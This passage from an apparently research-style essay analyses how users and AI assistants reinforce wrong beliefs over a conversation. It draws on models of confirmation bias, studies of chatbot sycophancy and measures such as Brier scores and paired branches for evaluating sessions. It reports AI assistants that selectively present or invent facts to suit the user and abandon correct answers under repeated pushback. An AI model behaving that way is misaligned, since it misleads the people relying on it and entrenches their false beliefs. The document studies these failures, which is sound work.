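| Right | 5% | 3% | 2% |

A wrong first signal raises the chance of a wrong belief after five signals by 21 percentage points for an unbiased reader and by 61 for a biased one. The unbiased reader eventually reaches the truth whichever signal came first, but a biased reader whose first signal was wrong has nearly an even chance of never reaching it.

Rabin and Schrag proved that a person who starts undecided can get stuck on the wrong hypothesis for ever only if

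$$q > 1 - \frac{1}{2\theta}.$$

This threshold is 17% when $\theta$ is 0.6, 33% when it is 0.75 and 44% when it is 0.9. Clear evidence can overcome a fairly strong bias, but weak evidence may not overcome even a slight one. In one of their examples, a person starts out 60% sure of something false, and the signals are right only 55% of the time. If he misreads a third of the signals that conflict with his belief, he has nearly an 80% chance of never changing his mind.

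The model leaves out one way that people sometimes recover from a wrong belief, which is to go back over old evidence and suddenly realise that the signs were there all along. The man might remember that he started the tablets five or six weeks before the cough began. Rabin and Schrag suspected that people do some of this, though they had found no psychological research on it.

### Do people misread evidence?

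Rabin and Schrag describe a 1964 experiment by Bruner and Potter, in which about 90 people watched blurred pictures come slowly into focus. Some people started watching when the picture was very blurred and others when it was only slightly blurred, but everyone stopped at the same level of sharpness. Fewer than a quarter of the first group identified the pictures, compared with more than half of the second. Guessing from a very blurred picture seems to have made the clearer one harder to recognize. However, people who had settled on a guess may have stopped paying attention, which is different from interpreting the new detail as support for their guess.

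Darley and Gross's 1983 experiment is a better test of whether people misread evidence. Seventy students judged the reading level of a nine-year-old girl after learning that she came from either a well-off or a poor background. Students who knew only her background placed her at grade 4.29 on average if they thought she was well-off and 3.90 if they thought she was poor, a gap of 0.39 grades. Among students who also watched a video of her answering some questions correctly and others incorrectly, the averages were 4.67 and 3.71, and the gap grew to 0.96. These two groups watched the same video and differed only in what the researchers had told them, so the video must have seemed to support opposite impressions.

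People who already disagree show a similar pattern. When Plous gave supporters and opponents of nuclear power the same account of the Three Mile Island accident and a false military alert, 54% of the supporters became more supportive and 45% of the opponents became more opposed. Only 7% of each group moved the other way. This result is weaker evidence of misreading, because the two groups might interpret such events differently regardless of their current beliefs.

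The effect can start before someone has made a decision. People tend to judge each new fact as more favourable to whichever option is already leading, which psychologists call *information distortion*. A small early lead can then grow even when the new evidence favours neither option. In the cough session, the assistant's first reply puts the allergy ahead.

Ambiguous evidence makes this bias more likely. Rabin and Schrag note that researchers haven't found it in simple visual judgments, and that a teacher with a fixed opinion of a pupil is less likely to misjudge a multiple-choice test than an unclear essay answer. The failure of the allergy tablets is also ambiguous, because it could mean that he has no allergy, that he chose the wrong tablet or that he hasn't waited long enough. A page that names lisinopril and says the cough can begin months later is much harder to misread.

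A wrong belief may keep influencing someone's reasoning even after they understand and accept a correction. In a well-known type of experiment, people read that a warehouse fire started near a cupboard full of paint and gas cylinders, and later learn that the cupboard was empty. Many still mention the paint or gas when they explain the fire. Psychologists call this the *continued influence effect*. The man might likewise agree that lisinopril is causing his cough and still buy a mattress cover to keep out dust mites.

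Wrong beliefs can still be corrected despite this effect. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, 955 people discussed a conspiracy theory or another unfounded belief of theirs with a model that used facts to argue against it. Their confidence in the belief fell significantly, whether they thought they were talking to an AI or to a human expert. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that GPT-4o could also create such beliefs, and that a later corrective conversation reversed them. The corrective conversations in both studies involved direct arguments against the false belief, which nobody is making in the cough session.

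### Research that raises confidence in a wrong answer

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested whether users who check an answer catch its mistakes, as part of a study of how people can supervise an AI that knows more than they do. The researchers hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language.

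For each question, participants rated how likely each answer was. They then read an answer from GPT-4 (June 2023 version) and rated the likelihoods again. Finally, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and gave a last rating. The researchers had told them that the model was usually but not always right. It was right on 36 of the 48 questions.

On average, people became more confident in the model's answer after the research, even when that answer was wrong. Half the participants also received research suggestions written by the same model, but these didn't help. After roughly 16 hours of research each, the two groups had 73% and 74% of answers correct, about the same as the 75% they would have had by accepting every answer from the model.

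Participants' explanations show that many mistook the absence of any contradiction for confirmation. One followed all the suggestions, found nothing that disputed the AI's answer, and concluded that the AI must be right. But the subjects were hard for a beginner, and experts judged only 39% of the suggested lines of research likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

Recchia and colleagues interpret the result as confirmation bias, but some increase in confidence would be reasonable. If someone looks for a contradiction and finds none, the answer is somewhat more likely to be right. Suppose a person thinks the answer has a 75% chance of being right, and a search would find a contradiction in 20% of cases where the answer is wrong and in none where it is right. An unsuccessful search should then raise their confidence from 75% to 79%. People may mistakenly raise it much further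 if they overestimate how likely their search was to expose a wrong answer.

The participants' research also had some value, since they moved towards the model's answer less when it was wrong than when it was right. Every participant saw the model's answer before researching the questions, so the study can't show how much that answer affected their reading.

An AI's answer can also remove the doubt that would make someone check. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people, using difficult questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. Participants could always decline to answer, but those with the advice available almost never did. They were right about a third as often as people without it, yet nearly twice as confident. Paying for accuracy and penalising mistakes made them more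 careful, but they still admitted ignorance far less often than people who had no AI. In Rabin and Schrag's model, a person reads evidence without bias while undecided and starts to misread it once he leans one way, so an assistant may trigger the bias by making people lean so readily.

### An assistant that bends the evidence

Users can also end up with a false belief even when they reason perfectly. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) try to explain how some people became convinced of bizarre ideas over long conversations with a chatbot. One accountant with no history of mental illness came to believe he was trapped in a false universe. The researchers model a user who follows Bayes' rule and a chatbot that is sometimes sycophantic.

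Say the question is whether vaccines are safe, and in truth they are. The user starts at 50–50. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, there is a 70% chance that she says so.
2. The chatbot privately draws two facts. Each has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth, like a news report that usually but not always gives the right impression.
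3. The chatbot reports one fact. With probability $\pi$ it is sycophantic and reports whatever would most strengthen the opinion she has just stated, inventing something if necessary. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

The chatbot agrees with whatever the user said last, without steering her toward any particular belief. Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations at each of eleven levels of sycophancy. They defined a catastrophic spiral as the user reaching 99% confidence in the false belief within 100 rounds.

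Each report multiplies or divides the user's odds by 1.5, so she needs 12 more reports on the false side than on the true side to reach 99%. With an impartial chatbot, the chance that this ever happens is below 1%. Catastrophic spirals were significantly more common with a chatbot that was sycophantic only 10% of the time, and their frequency rose with the rate of sycophancy, $\pi$, reaching 50% when the chatbot was always sycophantic. In that case, the reports carry no information about the world, and the user becomes certain of whichever opinion happened to take hold first.

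Chandra and colleagues also tried a chatbot that made things up at random, without regard to the user's opinion. It caused spirals too, but fewer at every level. False claims do harm by themselves, and more harm when they follow the user's beliefs.

This model is closely related to Rabin and Schrag's. A user who is already certain of the false belief states it every time, so the chance that the next report supports it is

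$$\pi + (1-\pi) \times 0.4 = 0.4 + 0.6\pi.$$

That is the same as $\theta^*$ with $\theta = 0.6$ and $q = \pi$. For someone who is sure of an error, a chatbot that slants half its reports toward the user's opinion has the same effect as a habit of misreading half of the conflicting evidence. In both cases, the error starts to reinforce itself when the rate passes one in six. The models differ for people who are still unsure, because an unsure user sometimes voices the true opinion, which the sycophantic chatbot then supports.

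### Why true facts and warnings weren't enough

Chandra and colleagues tested a chatbot that reported only true facts but chose whichever one suited the user. Catastrophic spirals were less common than with a chatbot that could invent claims, but they still rose with sycophancy, and the increase was significant even at 10% sycophancy.

A chatbot can mislead with true facts. Each fact has a 40% chance of giving the wrong impression, so if the chatbot has two to choose from, the chance that at least one is misleading is $1 - 0.6^2 = 0.64$. When a user states the false belief, a sycophantic chatbot can therefore offer a true fact that supports it 64% of the time, whereas an impartial one would do so 40% of the time. If the user is sure of the error, each fact they receive is more likely to support it than to count against it when $\pi$ is above about 42%. That threshold was 17% when the chatbot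 could invent facts, so limiting it to true ones helps a good deal but doesn't solve the problem. A chatbot with more facts to choose from could do more damage, since it would nearly always have a misleading one available.

The other remedy was to warn the user. The warned user knew exactly how a sycophantic chatbot behaves, but not how sycophantic this one was, so she had to work that out at the same time as whether vaccines are safe. She fell into far fewer spirals, but at sycophancy levels from 10% to 50% they were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, the problem shrank because constant agreement is easy to spot, and she stopped believing the chatbot.

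A moderately sycophantic chatbot is harder to deal with because its reports are still moderately informative, so a user who ignored them would lose good evidence. She is right to give them some weight, but in an unlucky conversation they lead her to the wrong answer.

Combining the remedies did not eliminate the effect either. When the user was warned and the chatbot reported only true facts, catastrophic spirals were more common than at baseline once sycophancy reached 20%. The truthful chatbot misled warned users more than the one that made things up, probably because selective truths are harder to detect than fabrications.

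These results are about imaginary users who hear only from the chatbot. They never read a newspaper or talk to a friend, which are the most likely sources of a correction. The unwarned user also isn't an ideal reasoner in every sense, because she trusts an untrustworthy source. Real people might do worse than these users because they also misread evidence, or better because they have other sources. In the experiments on conspiracy beliefs, telling GPT-4o to use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote them. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that selective facts are harmless over a hundred rounds with a chatbot that keeps agreeing.

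The key quantity is $\pi$, how often real assistants behave like the sycophantic chatbot. Chandra and colleagues cite a 2025 study for a rough figure of 50–70% across leading models of the time. If $\pi$ were that high, it would be well past both tipping points. But studies of sycophancy usually measure how often a model gives in when a user objects, which isn't quite the same as how often it selects evidence to please the user.

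### How assistants respond to pressure

In *TRUTH DECAY*, Liu, Akalin and colleagues (2025) measured how an assistant's answers change when a user keeps challenging them. They tested Claude Haiku, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B on multiple-choice questions with up to seven follow-ups, in which the user criticised the answer, asked whether the model was sure, cited other people's opinions or stated a different answer as fact.

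On a set of hard academic questions with ten options each, Claude changed its wrong first answers up to 50% of the time by the fourth turn, compared with only about 10% for its right ones. On its own, this result suggests that wrong answers are easy to change, which would make recovery more likely.

But a changed answer isn't necessarily a corrected one. Suppose that at each turn the model replaces a right answer with a wrong one with probability $a$, and a wrong answer with the right one with probability $r$. After many turns, its accuracy settles at

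$$\frac{r}{a+r}.$$

If $a$ is 10% and the model always switches to the correct answer when it changes a wrong one, so that $r$ is 50%, accuracy settles at 83%. If the model instead switches to one of the other nine options at random, $r$ is about 5.6% and accuracy settles at 36%.

The measured results look more like the second case. When the user criticised its answers, Claude's accuracy fell from 77% to 30% by the seventh follow-up. GPT-4o-mini's fell from 49% to 27% on the hard academic questions. Llama's ended between 3% and 9% whatever form the pressure took, and telling it to be sceptical of the user didn't noticeably help. Since the challenges often pushed towards a wrong answer, the results are better evidence of how models respond to a mistaken user than of how they respond to a good objection.

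These three were small models from 2024, but the problem persists. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* (2026) reports on research backed by UNESCO and University College London, in which all 15 models tested gave up accurate answers about the climate after users pushed back.

For a 2026 paper in *Scientific Reports*, Jordan Rodriguez and colleagues at the University of Arizona wrote 100 false statements, such as "All fungi are plants", and sent each one to a model 50 times in a row in the same conversation. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3 70B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

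Hedrih (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* that GPT-3.5 agreed with 3 of the 100 false statements the first time and 18 the fiftieth time. In some conversations it switched back and forth between agreeing and disagreeing. Over all 5,000 replies, it agreed 12.3% of the time, compared with 3.1% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, less than 1.5% for four others and 0.08% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most of these models resisted repetition well, so a user who simply insists on a common falsehood usually won't get a model to agree.

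At least one model was more easily swayed by argument. ScholarPeer's *Repeated Falsehoods Can Make AI Models Change Their Minds* (2026) also reports a test with a series of 33 increasingly forceful messages, ending in insults. DeepSeek-R1 agreed with the falsehood in 22.2% of its replies. That figure is uncertain because its replies were often sarcastic and the people scoring them disagreed about what they meant.

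The most useful result for recovery came from a third experiment, in which the researchers took replies where a model had agreed with a falsehood and gave them to the same model in a new conversation. Four of the seven models corrected every one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected none, but it had made only four errors. The four successful models evidently had the knowledge they needed and had gone wrong because of the earlier conversation. In the snowballing experiments, GPT-4 likewise recognised most of its own false claims in a separate conversation. Within a conversation, models seldom take a claim back unprompted.

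The man with the cough politely asks questions that take the allergy for granted, and neither study measured the effect of such questions. Their influence might be weaker than that of open pressure, because he doesn't argue or demand agreement. It might also be harder for the assistant to notice, because he never states the false claim directly.

### What it takes to recover

The two failures can combine. Suppose a user is sure of something false, the assistant bends a share $\pi$ of its reports and the user misreads a share $q$ of the conflicting ones that get through. A piece of evidence against the error now has to survive both steps. The chance that the next report seems to support the error is

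$$1 - \theta(1-\pi)(1-q).$$

With $\theta = 0.6$, an assistant that bends 10% of its reports leaves this chance at 46%, so on balance the evidence still moves the user towards the truth. The same is true if the user misreads 10% of the reports instead. Together, the two biases raise the chance to 51%, which is just enough for the error to start growing. An assistant and a user who each have a fairly harmless bias can therefore get stuck on an error together, and testing either of them alone would miss this.

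Better evidence makes the user and assistant much more robust to distortion and misreading. If each report points to the truth 90% of the time, the assistant can distort a quarter of the reports and the user can misread a quarter of the rest, and the balance still just favours the truth. Once the balance favours the error, more evidence of the same weak kind doesn't help, and it gives the user more opportunities to become confident in the error.

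Asking more questions about antihistamines probably won't help the man much. He would learn more from evidence that is hard to misread and doesn't come through the assistant. If his doctor replaces the lisinopril with a different type of blood pressure drug and the cough disappears over the following weeks, he will find it hard to blame the dust mites.

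## Scoring a session by what the user ends up believing

Once the doctor has changed the tablet and the cough has gone, an evaluator knows the right answer and can score the man's session. A natural first measure is the probability he gave, when he closed the chat, that the tablet was to blame. If he said 5%, the session went badly, even though four of the five replies were correct. The evaluator needs separate measurements to tell whether he would have done better without an assistant, how long he held the wrong belief, and how much of it came from the first reply.

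### Measuring the final belief

*Final accuracy* is the share of users who favour the right answer when the session ends. It is easy to collect, but a user who is 51% sure of the right answer counts the same as one who is 99% sure. The assistant also gets credit for whatever users already knew.

An evaluator can allow for prior knowledge by asking users what they believe beforehand and measuring the *gain over the starting belief*. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), people judged whether the person in a picture was over 21, before and after seeing an AI's recommendation. Their accuracy rose 4.4 points, from 61.8% to 66.2%. The recommendations were right 76.3% of the time, so an evaluator who scored only the AI's answers, as if people always copied them, would have estimated a gain of 14.5 points, more than three times the actual one.

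Part of a gain may not come from the assistant, since people also learn by reading and thinking. To find the *gain over a control group*, the evaluator gives the assistant to a random half of the participants and compares the two halves at the end. In the experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, this comparison exposed the harm done by wrong AI advice. The result depends on what the control group does instead, because an assistant might help more than doing nothing but less than calling a pharmacist. An average gain of zero could mean that nobody's beliefs changed, or that half the users improved and the other half got worse.

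None of these measures takes confidence into account. In the study by Wu and colleagues, people's beliefs about factual claims moved towards the ends of the scale after they read the AI's reply. That is an improvement only if they also became right more often. *Calibration* is the match between confidence and accuracy. When people are well calibrated, about 80% of the answers to which they give an 80% chance are right. Measuring calibration takes many sessions, since any one answer is either right or wrong. Someone who knows nothing can still be perfectly calibrated by saying 50% to every yes/no question, if half the answers are yes.

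### The Brier score

The Brier score combines accuracy and confidence in one number. If a user gives the true answer a probability of $p$, the score is the squared error

$$B = (1-p)^2.$$

Lower scores are better. A user who is certain of the truth scores 0, one who gives it a 50% probability scores 0.25, and one who is certain of a falsehood scores 1.

The reason for squaring the error is that it makes honesty the best policy. Suppose the tablet is the cause in 40% of men with this history, and a well-informed man says so. Over many such men, his average score is 0.24. A man who always says 95% does brilliantly whenever the tablet is the cause, but his average is 0.54. In general, if a claim is true with probability $q$ and someone reports $r$, the expected score is

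$$(r-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

Only the first term depends on the report, and it is smallest when $r = q$. Statisticians call a score with this property a *proper scoring rule*. The plain distance between the report and the truth isn't one. On that measure, the man who honestly says 40% averages 0.48, and he could lower that to 0.40 by claiming to be sure that the tablet isn't the cause.

Published Brier scores aren't always comparable. *Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) uses a version that adds up the squared errors for every possible answer, which doubles the score on a question with two answers. The same paper describes another proper rule, the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes much more severely. It equals $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the user gave the true answer. If a user gives the truth a 1% chance instead of 10%, the logarithmic score doubles from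 2.3 to 4.6, while the Brier score rises only from 0.81 to 0.98. One user who gives the truth a 0% chance makes the average logarithmic score infinite, so the Brier score is more practical for people who type 0% without meaning it literally.

Neither score covers what the user decides to do. A man who puts only a 30% chance on the tablet has a poor Brier score of 0.49, but if he mentions it to his doctor he has made a good decision, because asking takes little effort. The evaluator should record the decision separately.

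### Two routes to the same belief

Ana and Ben each spend four turns on the same question. The table shows the probability each assigns to the true answer after every turn.

| | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's probability | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.80 | |
| Ana's squared error | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.33 |
| Ben's probability | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.80 | |
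| Ben's squared error | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

Both end with an error of 0.04, so every measure of the final belief treats them alike. But Ana was badly wrong for two turns, and people don't always stay for four. If a user is equally likely to leave after any turn, the average in the last column is the error they can expect to leave with. More generally, if a share $w_t$ of users leaves after turn $t$, the expected error is

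$$\sum_t w_t B_t.$$

If 10% of users leave after each of the first three turns and 70% stay to the end, Ana's route has an expected error of 0.16 and Ben's 0.05. But real users don't leave at random. After turn one, Ana gives the wrong answer an 80% chance of being right, so she may well decide she has her answer and leave.

The average error doesn't depend on the direction in which a user's beliefs move. A user who goes through Ana's steps in reverse, from 0.8 down to 0.2, has the same average error but ends up misled. So an evaluator needs both the average and the final score.

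*Turns to recovery* is the number of turns before a user favours the truth again after an error. Ana recovers at turn three. Averaging this number over recoveries can mislead because it leaves out users who never recover. Suppose one assistant's users recover in nine sessions out of ten, always after four turns, and another's recover in one session out of ten, after a single turn. The average makes the second assistant look four times better. Reporting the share of users who have recovered by each turn avoids this problem.

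*Error persistence* describes the same sessions from the other side, as the share in which the error is still alive at a given turn. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, measured it in a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. On trivia questions, 81 of the model's wrong answers survived one request to answer again. Repeating the request up to turn five corrected two of them. When the user supplied the right answer, the model adopted it in 75–95% of cases, depending on the wording. (It often adopted plausible wrong answers too, so this wasn't necessarily recognition of the truth.)

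Tran also asked the model the questions in a new chat, which corrected none of the 81 errors. The earlier conversation therefore can't have been what made those errors persist, because the model made them without it. High persistence doesn't prove that an early error did any damage. To show that, the evaluator needs to know what would have happened without the error.

### Paired branches

Hard questions cause both early errors and bad endings, so comparing how ordinary sessions end with and without an early assistant error gives a misleading picture of the error's effect.

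Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard. The assistant makes an early error on 10% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones. Users end up wrong on 10% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones, whether or not there was an early error, so the errors have no effect. Yet users end up wrong in 52% of the sessions with an early error, compared with 28% of the rest. Difficulty accounts for the whole 24-point gap. An evaluator can try to adjust for difficulty, but it is hard to measure, and misleading wording in a question could also make both early errors and wrong final beliefs more likely.

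Paired branches remove the problem by creating the error on purpose:

1. Choose a question with a known answer, such as what is causing the man's cough.
2. Write two first replies with the same length, tone and level of detail. One says that the tablet could be the cause, and the other rules it out.
3. Start two copies of the session that differ only in that reply. A simulated user can go through both. A real person can't forget the first copy, so with people the evaluator assigns each participant to one reply at random.
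4. Let both copies run without interference. In one the man will ask about his tablet, and in the other he will ask about antihistamines. Those different questions are part of the effect, so the evaluator shouldn't force them to match.
5. Measure the outcome the same way in both copies and subtract.

With Brier scores, the effect of the early error at turn $t$, averaged over $n$ pairs, is

$$E_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[B_{i,t}(\text{wrong first reply}) - B_{i,t}(\text{right first reply})\right].$$

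Xiao and Yu used this paired contrast on search agents; here the outcome is a user's belief. If Ana and Ben were the two copies of one user, the effect would be 0.55 at turn one, 0.43 at turn two, 0.12 at turn three and 0 at turn four, which is a large early error followed by a complete recovery. An evaluator has to average over many pairs, because runs of the same instruction varied widely in Laban and Hayashi's experiment even when nothing was planted in them.

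Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, studied 482 conversations between simulated users with psychiatric vulnerabilities and nine chatbots, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In each conversation, they found the first reply that an automatic judge scored at least 7 out of 10 for concerning behaviour, then continued the conversation once with that reply and once with a safer rewrite. Over the next five turns, replies that followed the safer rewrite scored about 0.4 points lower, and the gap didn't shrink significantly.

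That is a modest but lasting effect from one message. The outcome was the chatbot's behaviour, not anything the user came to believe. The judge also read the whole preceding conversation, so the original bad reply may have coloured its view of the later ones. (In the same study, the average score of a conversation's turns correlated at 0.87 with its score as a whole. This is decent evidence for per-turn scoring, although closely related Claude models supplied both sets of scores.)

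The comparison branch needs some care, as Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) found when they studied single answers in *From Architecture to Output*. They took 111 answers in which GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3.6-27B or the smaller ALLaM-2-7B had stated a wrong fact and then built on it. They cut each answer off at the wrong fact, inserted the correct one and let the model continue. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. The first error appears to have caused about half of the later ones.

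But inserting a different wrong fact worked just as well. It left 61% of the continuations free of errors, compared with 55% for the correct fact, a difference that could easily be chance. Any replacement may break the chain of detail that the original fact had supported. Selection may also have contributed, because Sadi and colleagues chose only answers that built further claims on the wrong fact. Nearly all of those answers contained a later error, so a fresh continuation had room to do better. When asked directly, the models got only 2 of the 111 facts right.

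An evaluator should plant the first reply in both branches, rather than edit one session and leave the other untouched, and should add a third branch with a different wrong answer. If the man does just as badly after being told he has acid reflux, the harm comes from overlooking the tablet, not from anything specific to allergies. The wrong replies should be mistakes that assistants actually make.

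Paired branches measure how much an early error matters, but not how often one occurs. If a wrong first reply adds 0.4 to the final Brier score and the assistant's first reply is wrong in 5% of sessions, early errors add 0.02 to its average score. An assistant whose errors persist more but occur less often could still be the better one.

### Does the assistant stay right?

Most published scores measure the assistant's belief instead of the user's, because a program can easily question a model after every turn. These scores are still useful because an assistant that has moved from a true belief to a false one is unlikely to lead the user back to the true one.

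Li, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Firm or Fickle?*, challenged models up to eight times on questions they had answered correctly, with messages such as "Are you sure?" or a claim of expertise. They argue that average accuracy over the challenges hides the timing of failures. A model that is wrong in round one and right in round two has the same average as one that does the reverse. Their *position-weighted consistency* gives earlier rounds more weight:

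$$f_\gamma(s) = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} s_i\,\gamma^i, \qquad 0 < \gamma < \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Here $s_i$ is 1 if the model still gives the right answer at position $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. The table shows results for six models from 2024 and early 2025.

| Model | Accuracy before any challenge | Average accuracy under challenge | Position-weighted consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78% | 71% | 1.69 |
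| Qwen2.5-Max | 73% | 61% | 1.64 |
| Mistral Large | 65% | 50% | 1.53 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85% | 63% | 1.51 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65% | 42% | 1.45 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 70% | 42% | 1.25 |

Claude had the best first answers and the second-best average under challenge, but came fourth on consistency.

Because $\gamma$ must be below one half, each position outweighs all the later ones combined. If $\gamma = 0.4$, a model that is right once and then wrong four times scores 1, while a model that is wrong once and then right four times scores only 0.65. That ranking is backwards for someone who reads to the end, but it makes sense if people leave quickly. When a fixed share of the remaining users leaves after every turn, the share of all users who leave after turn $i$ is proportional to $\gamma^i$. In that case, $\gamma$ is below one half only if more than half of the remaining users leave each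 time. An evaluator who knows what share of users leaves after each turn can use those shares as weights instead.

Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, are stricter still. They took multiple-choice medical questions and introduced the wrong options one at a time, as suggestions, after the model had chosen the right answer. *Conviction* at turn $T$ is the share of questions on which the model has never left that answer. If $r_{i,t}$ is 1 when the model gives the right answer to question $i$ at turn $t$ and 0 when it doesn't, then over $n$ questions

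$$C_T = \frac{\sum_i r_{i,1}\,r_{i,2}\cdots r_{i,T}}{n}.$$

The product becomes 0 at the first turn with a wrong answer and stays there, so a model gets no credit for recovering. A model that gives in to 10% of suggestions keeps only 73% of its right answers after three suggestions. For most of the 17 models, conviction at the end was lower than accuracy when they saw all the options at once. Guo and colleagues call this difference the *conversation tax*.

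GPT-5.2, which the researchers tested in January 2026, lost only 2.3 points on difficult published cases. When they removed the right option, so that the model had to keep answering "none of the above", it lost 29.5 points. GPT-5.2 was therefore much better at sticking to a diagnosis than at continuing to withhold one. The man with the cough would have been better off with an assistant that could keep saying it wasn't sure.

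An assistant also has to change its mind at the right moment. Guo and colleagues measure *flexibility* by offering the model the right option after it has rejected a wrong one, and counting how often it accepts. Many models accepted wrong options almost as often, so flexibility means little unless the evaluator subtracts the rate for wrong suggestions. The test also starts from a correct rejection, and an assistant that has already told the man he has an allergy might be less likely to change its answer.

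### Asking without disturbing the session

All these scores depend on measuring a belief mid-conversation, and asking about a belief can change it. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, sent six models up to four persuasive messages in favour of a false answer. After each message, they asked a separate yes/no question and kept that exchange out of the conversation history. *Accuracy at turn n* is the share of these checks that the model gets right. The checks can detect that a model has changed its answer even when its reply still argues against the user.

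On general-knowledge questions, GPT-4o-mini scored 84% for robustness, the share of cases in which it hadn't switched from a right answer to a wrong one by the fourth message. On questions about medical research it scored 43%. In a version where the models also had to state their confidence, they gave in sooner.

People can be just as sensitive to being asked what they believe. Qiao and Lagnado found that later evidence had more influence on people who gave a probability after every item. An evaluator who asks the man for a percentage at each turn may therefore make him easier to correct than he would be in ordinary use. The evaluator can leave the question out of a model's history but can't remove it from a person's memory. Instead, the evaluator can ask each person only once, with different people asked at different turns.

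Deciding what counts as a model's belief is also difficult. Tran measured four signals in the same conversations: the model's stated confidence, the probability of the words in its answer, the probability it gave to that answer being true, and a probe of its internal activity. In Qwen2.5-7B, these signals often moved in different directions. Stated confidence fell as the user kept talking, even when accuracy was steady or rising, while the probability of the wording often rose.

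### Comparing a path of beliefs with the ideal one

A right-or-wrong check can't tell whether a model reacts too strongly to each piece of evidence or too weakly. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, compared whole paths of belief with those of a perfect Bayesian reasoner. In the simplest task, a model watches a biased coin land 100 times and gives a probability for heads after each flip. After $h$ heads in $t$ flips, starting with no idea of the bias, the ideal answer is

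$$\frac{1+h}{2+t}.$$

Eight heads in ten flips should therefore lead to an estimate of 75%. The study covered seven open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The smaller models' estimates tended to stay too close to 50%, while the larger models' estimates often went too far towards 0 or 100%.

A second task is closer to an inquiry, because the model has to use one belief to form another. It sees a stranger's film ratings one by one, works out which of four types of viewer the stranger is, and predicts the rating of a new film. Samanta and colleagues measured the gap between the model's probabilities $p$ and the ideal ones $p^*$ with the *total variation distance*,

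$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k - p^*_k|,$$

which runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. On the type of viewer, the largest Llama was closer to the ideal than the smallest, at 0.45 against 0.61. On the predicted rating it was further away, at 0.53 against 0.28. Some gap was inevitable because the ideal reasoner had more detailed information, but that doesn't explain why the larger model did worse. A model can evidently hold a better belief and still give a worse prediction, so an evaluator should measure the one that the user will act on.

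### What the transcript contains, and where it went wrong

If the man ends up wrong, either the assistant never gave him the information he needed or he missed it. *CA-BED* (Arnould, Aziz and colleagues, 2026) used a test on murder mysteries that can help separate these cases. One model questioned five suspects and named a killer. Another model then read the transcript and also named a killer.

With ordinary prompting, the questioner was right in 28% of cases and the reader of the transcript in 95%. A method that planned its questions to reduce uncertainty raised the questioner's accuracy to 46% but lowered the reader's to 43%. Arnould and colleagues suggest that the ordinarily prompted questioner often guessed outright and had the guess confirmed, which made the reader's job easy.

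This test measures what a capable reader could learn from the conversation, not what the user or the assistant believes. It works best on invented cases with a fixed list of answers, because a reader may be able to answer a real case from prior knowledge. For example, a reader that knows about ACE inhibitors would name the tablet immediately, whatever the transcript contained.

Someone trying to improve the assistant also needs to know which turn to fix. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) defines a pair of reasoning chains for this purpose. They are identical before step $k$, where one contains a conclusion that doesn't follow from the earlier steps. Its later steps follow correctly from that mistake. Step $k$ is the *root error*, and the later steps propagate it. In the cough session, the root error is the first reply, and the advice about dust mites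 follows reasonably from it.

Finding the first mistake in a finished record is harder. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, planted mistakes in records of AI agents at work and asked 14 models to find the earliest wrong step. On the English records, accuracy ranged from 54% for Llama 3.1 8B to 76% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Qiu and colleagues asked models whether a record contained a mistake and gave half a point for "uncertain", hoping to reward honest doubt. But answering "uncertain" never has a higher expected score than guessing, because a model's best guess on a yes/no question has an expected score of at least 0.5. A model that is 60% sure, for example, has an expected score of 0.6 if it guesses and 0.5 if it answers "uncertain". A Brier score would have rewarded it for reporting 60%.

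### Questions without an agreed answer

Nearly all of these scores need an answer key, and many inquiries don't have one. People ask assistants whether to move closer to their parents, whether the minimum wage is too high and whether a war was justified. Li and colleagues dropped questions on such topics, including a set on moral disputes. Scores from questions with clear answers may be a poor guide to how an assistant handles the others.

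Later events answer some questions. A user worried about a minimum wage increase can estimate the probability that local unemployment will pass 6% within a year, and the evaluator can compute the Brier score when the figures come out. But the user may care more about something the figures can't settle, such as what a fair wage is.

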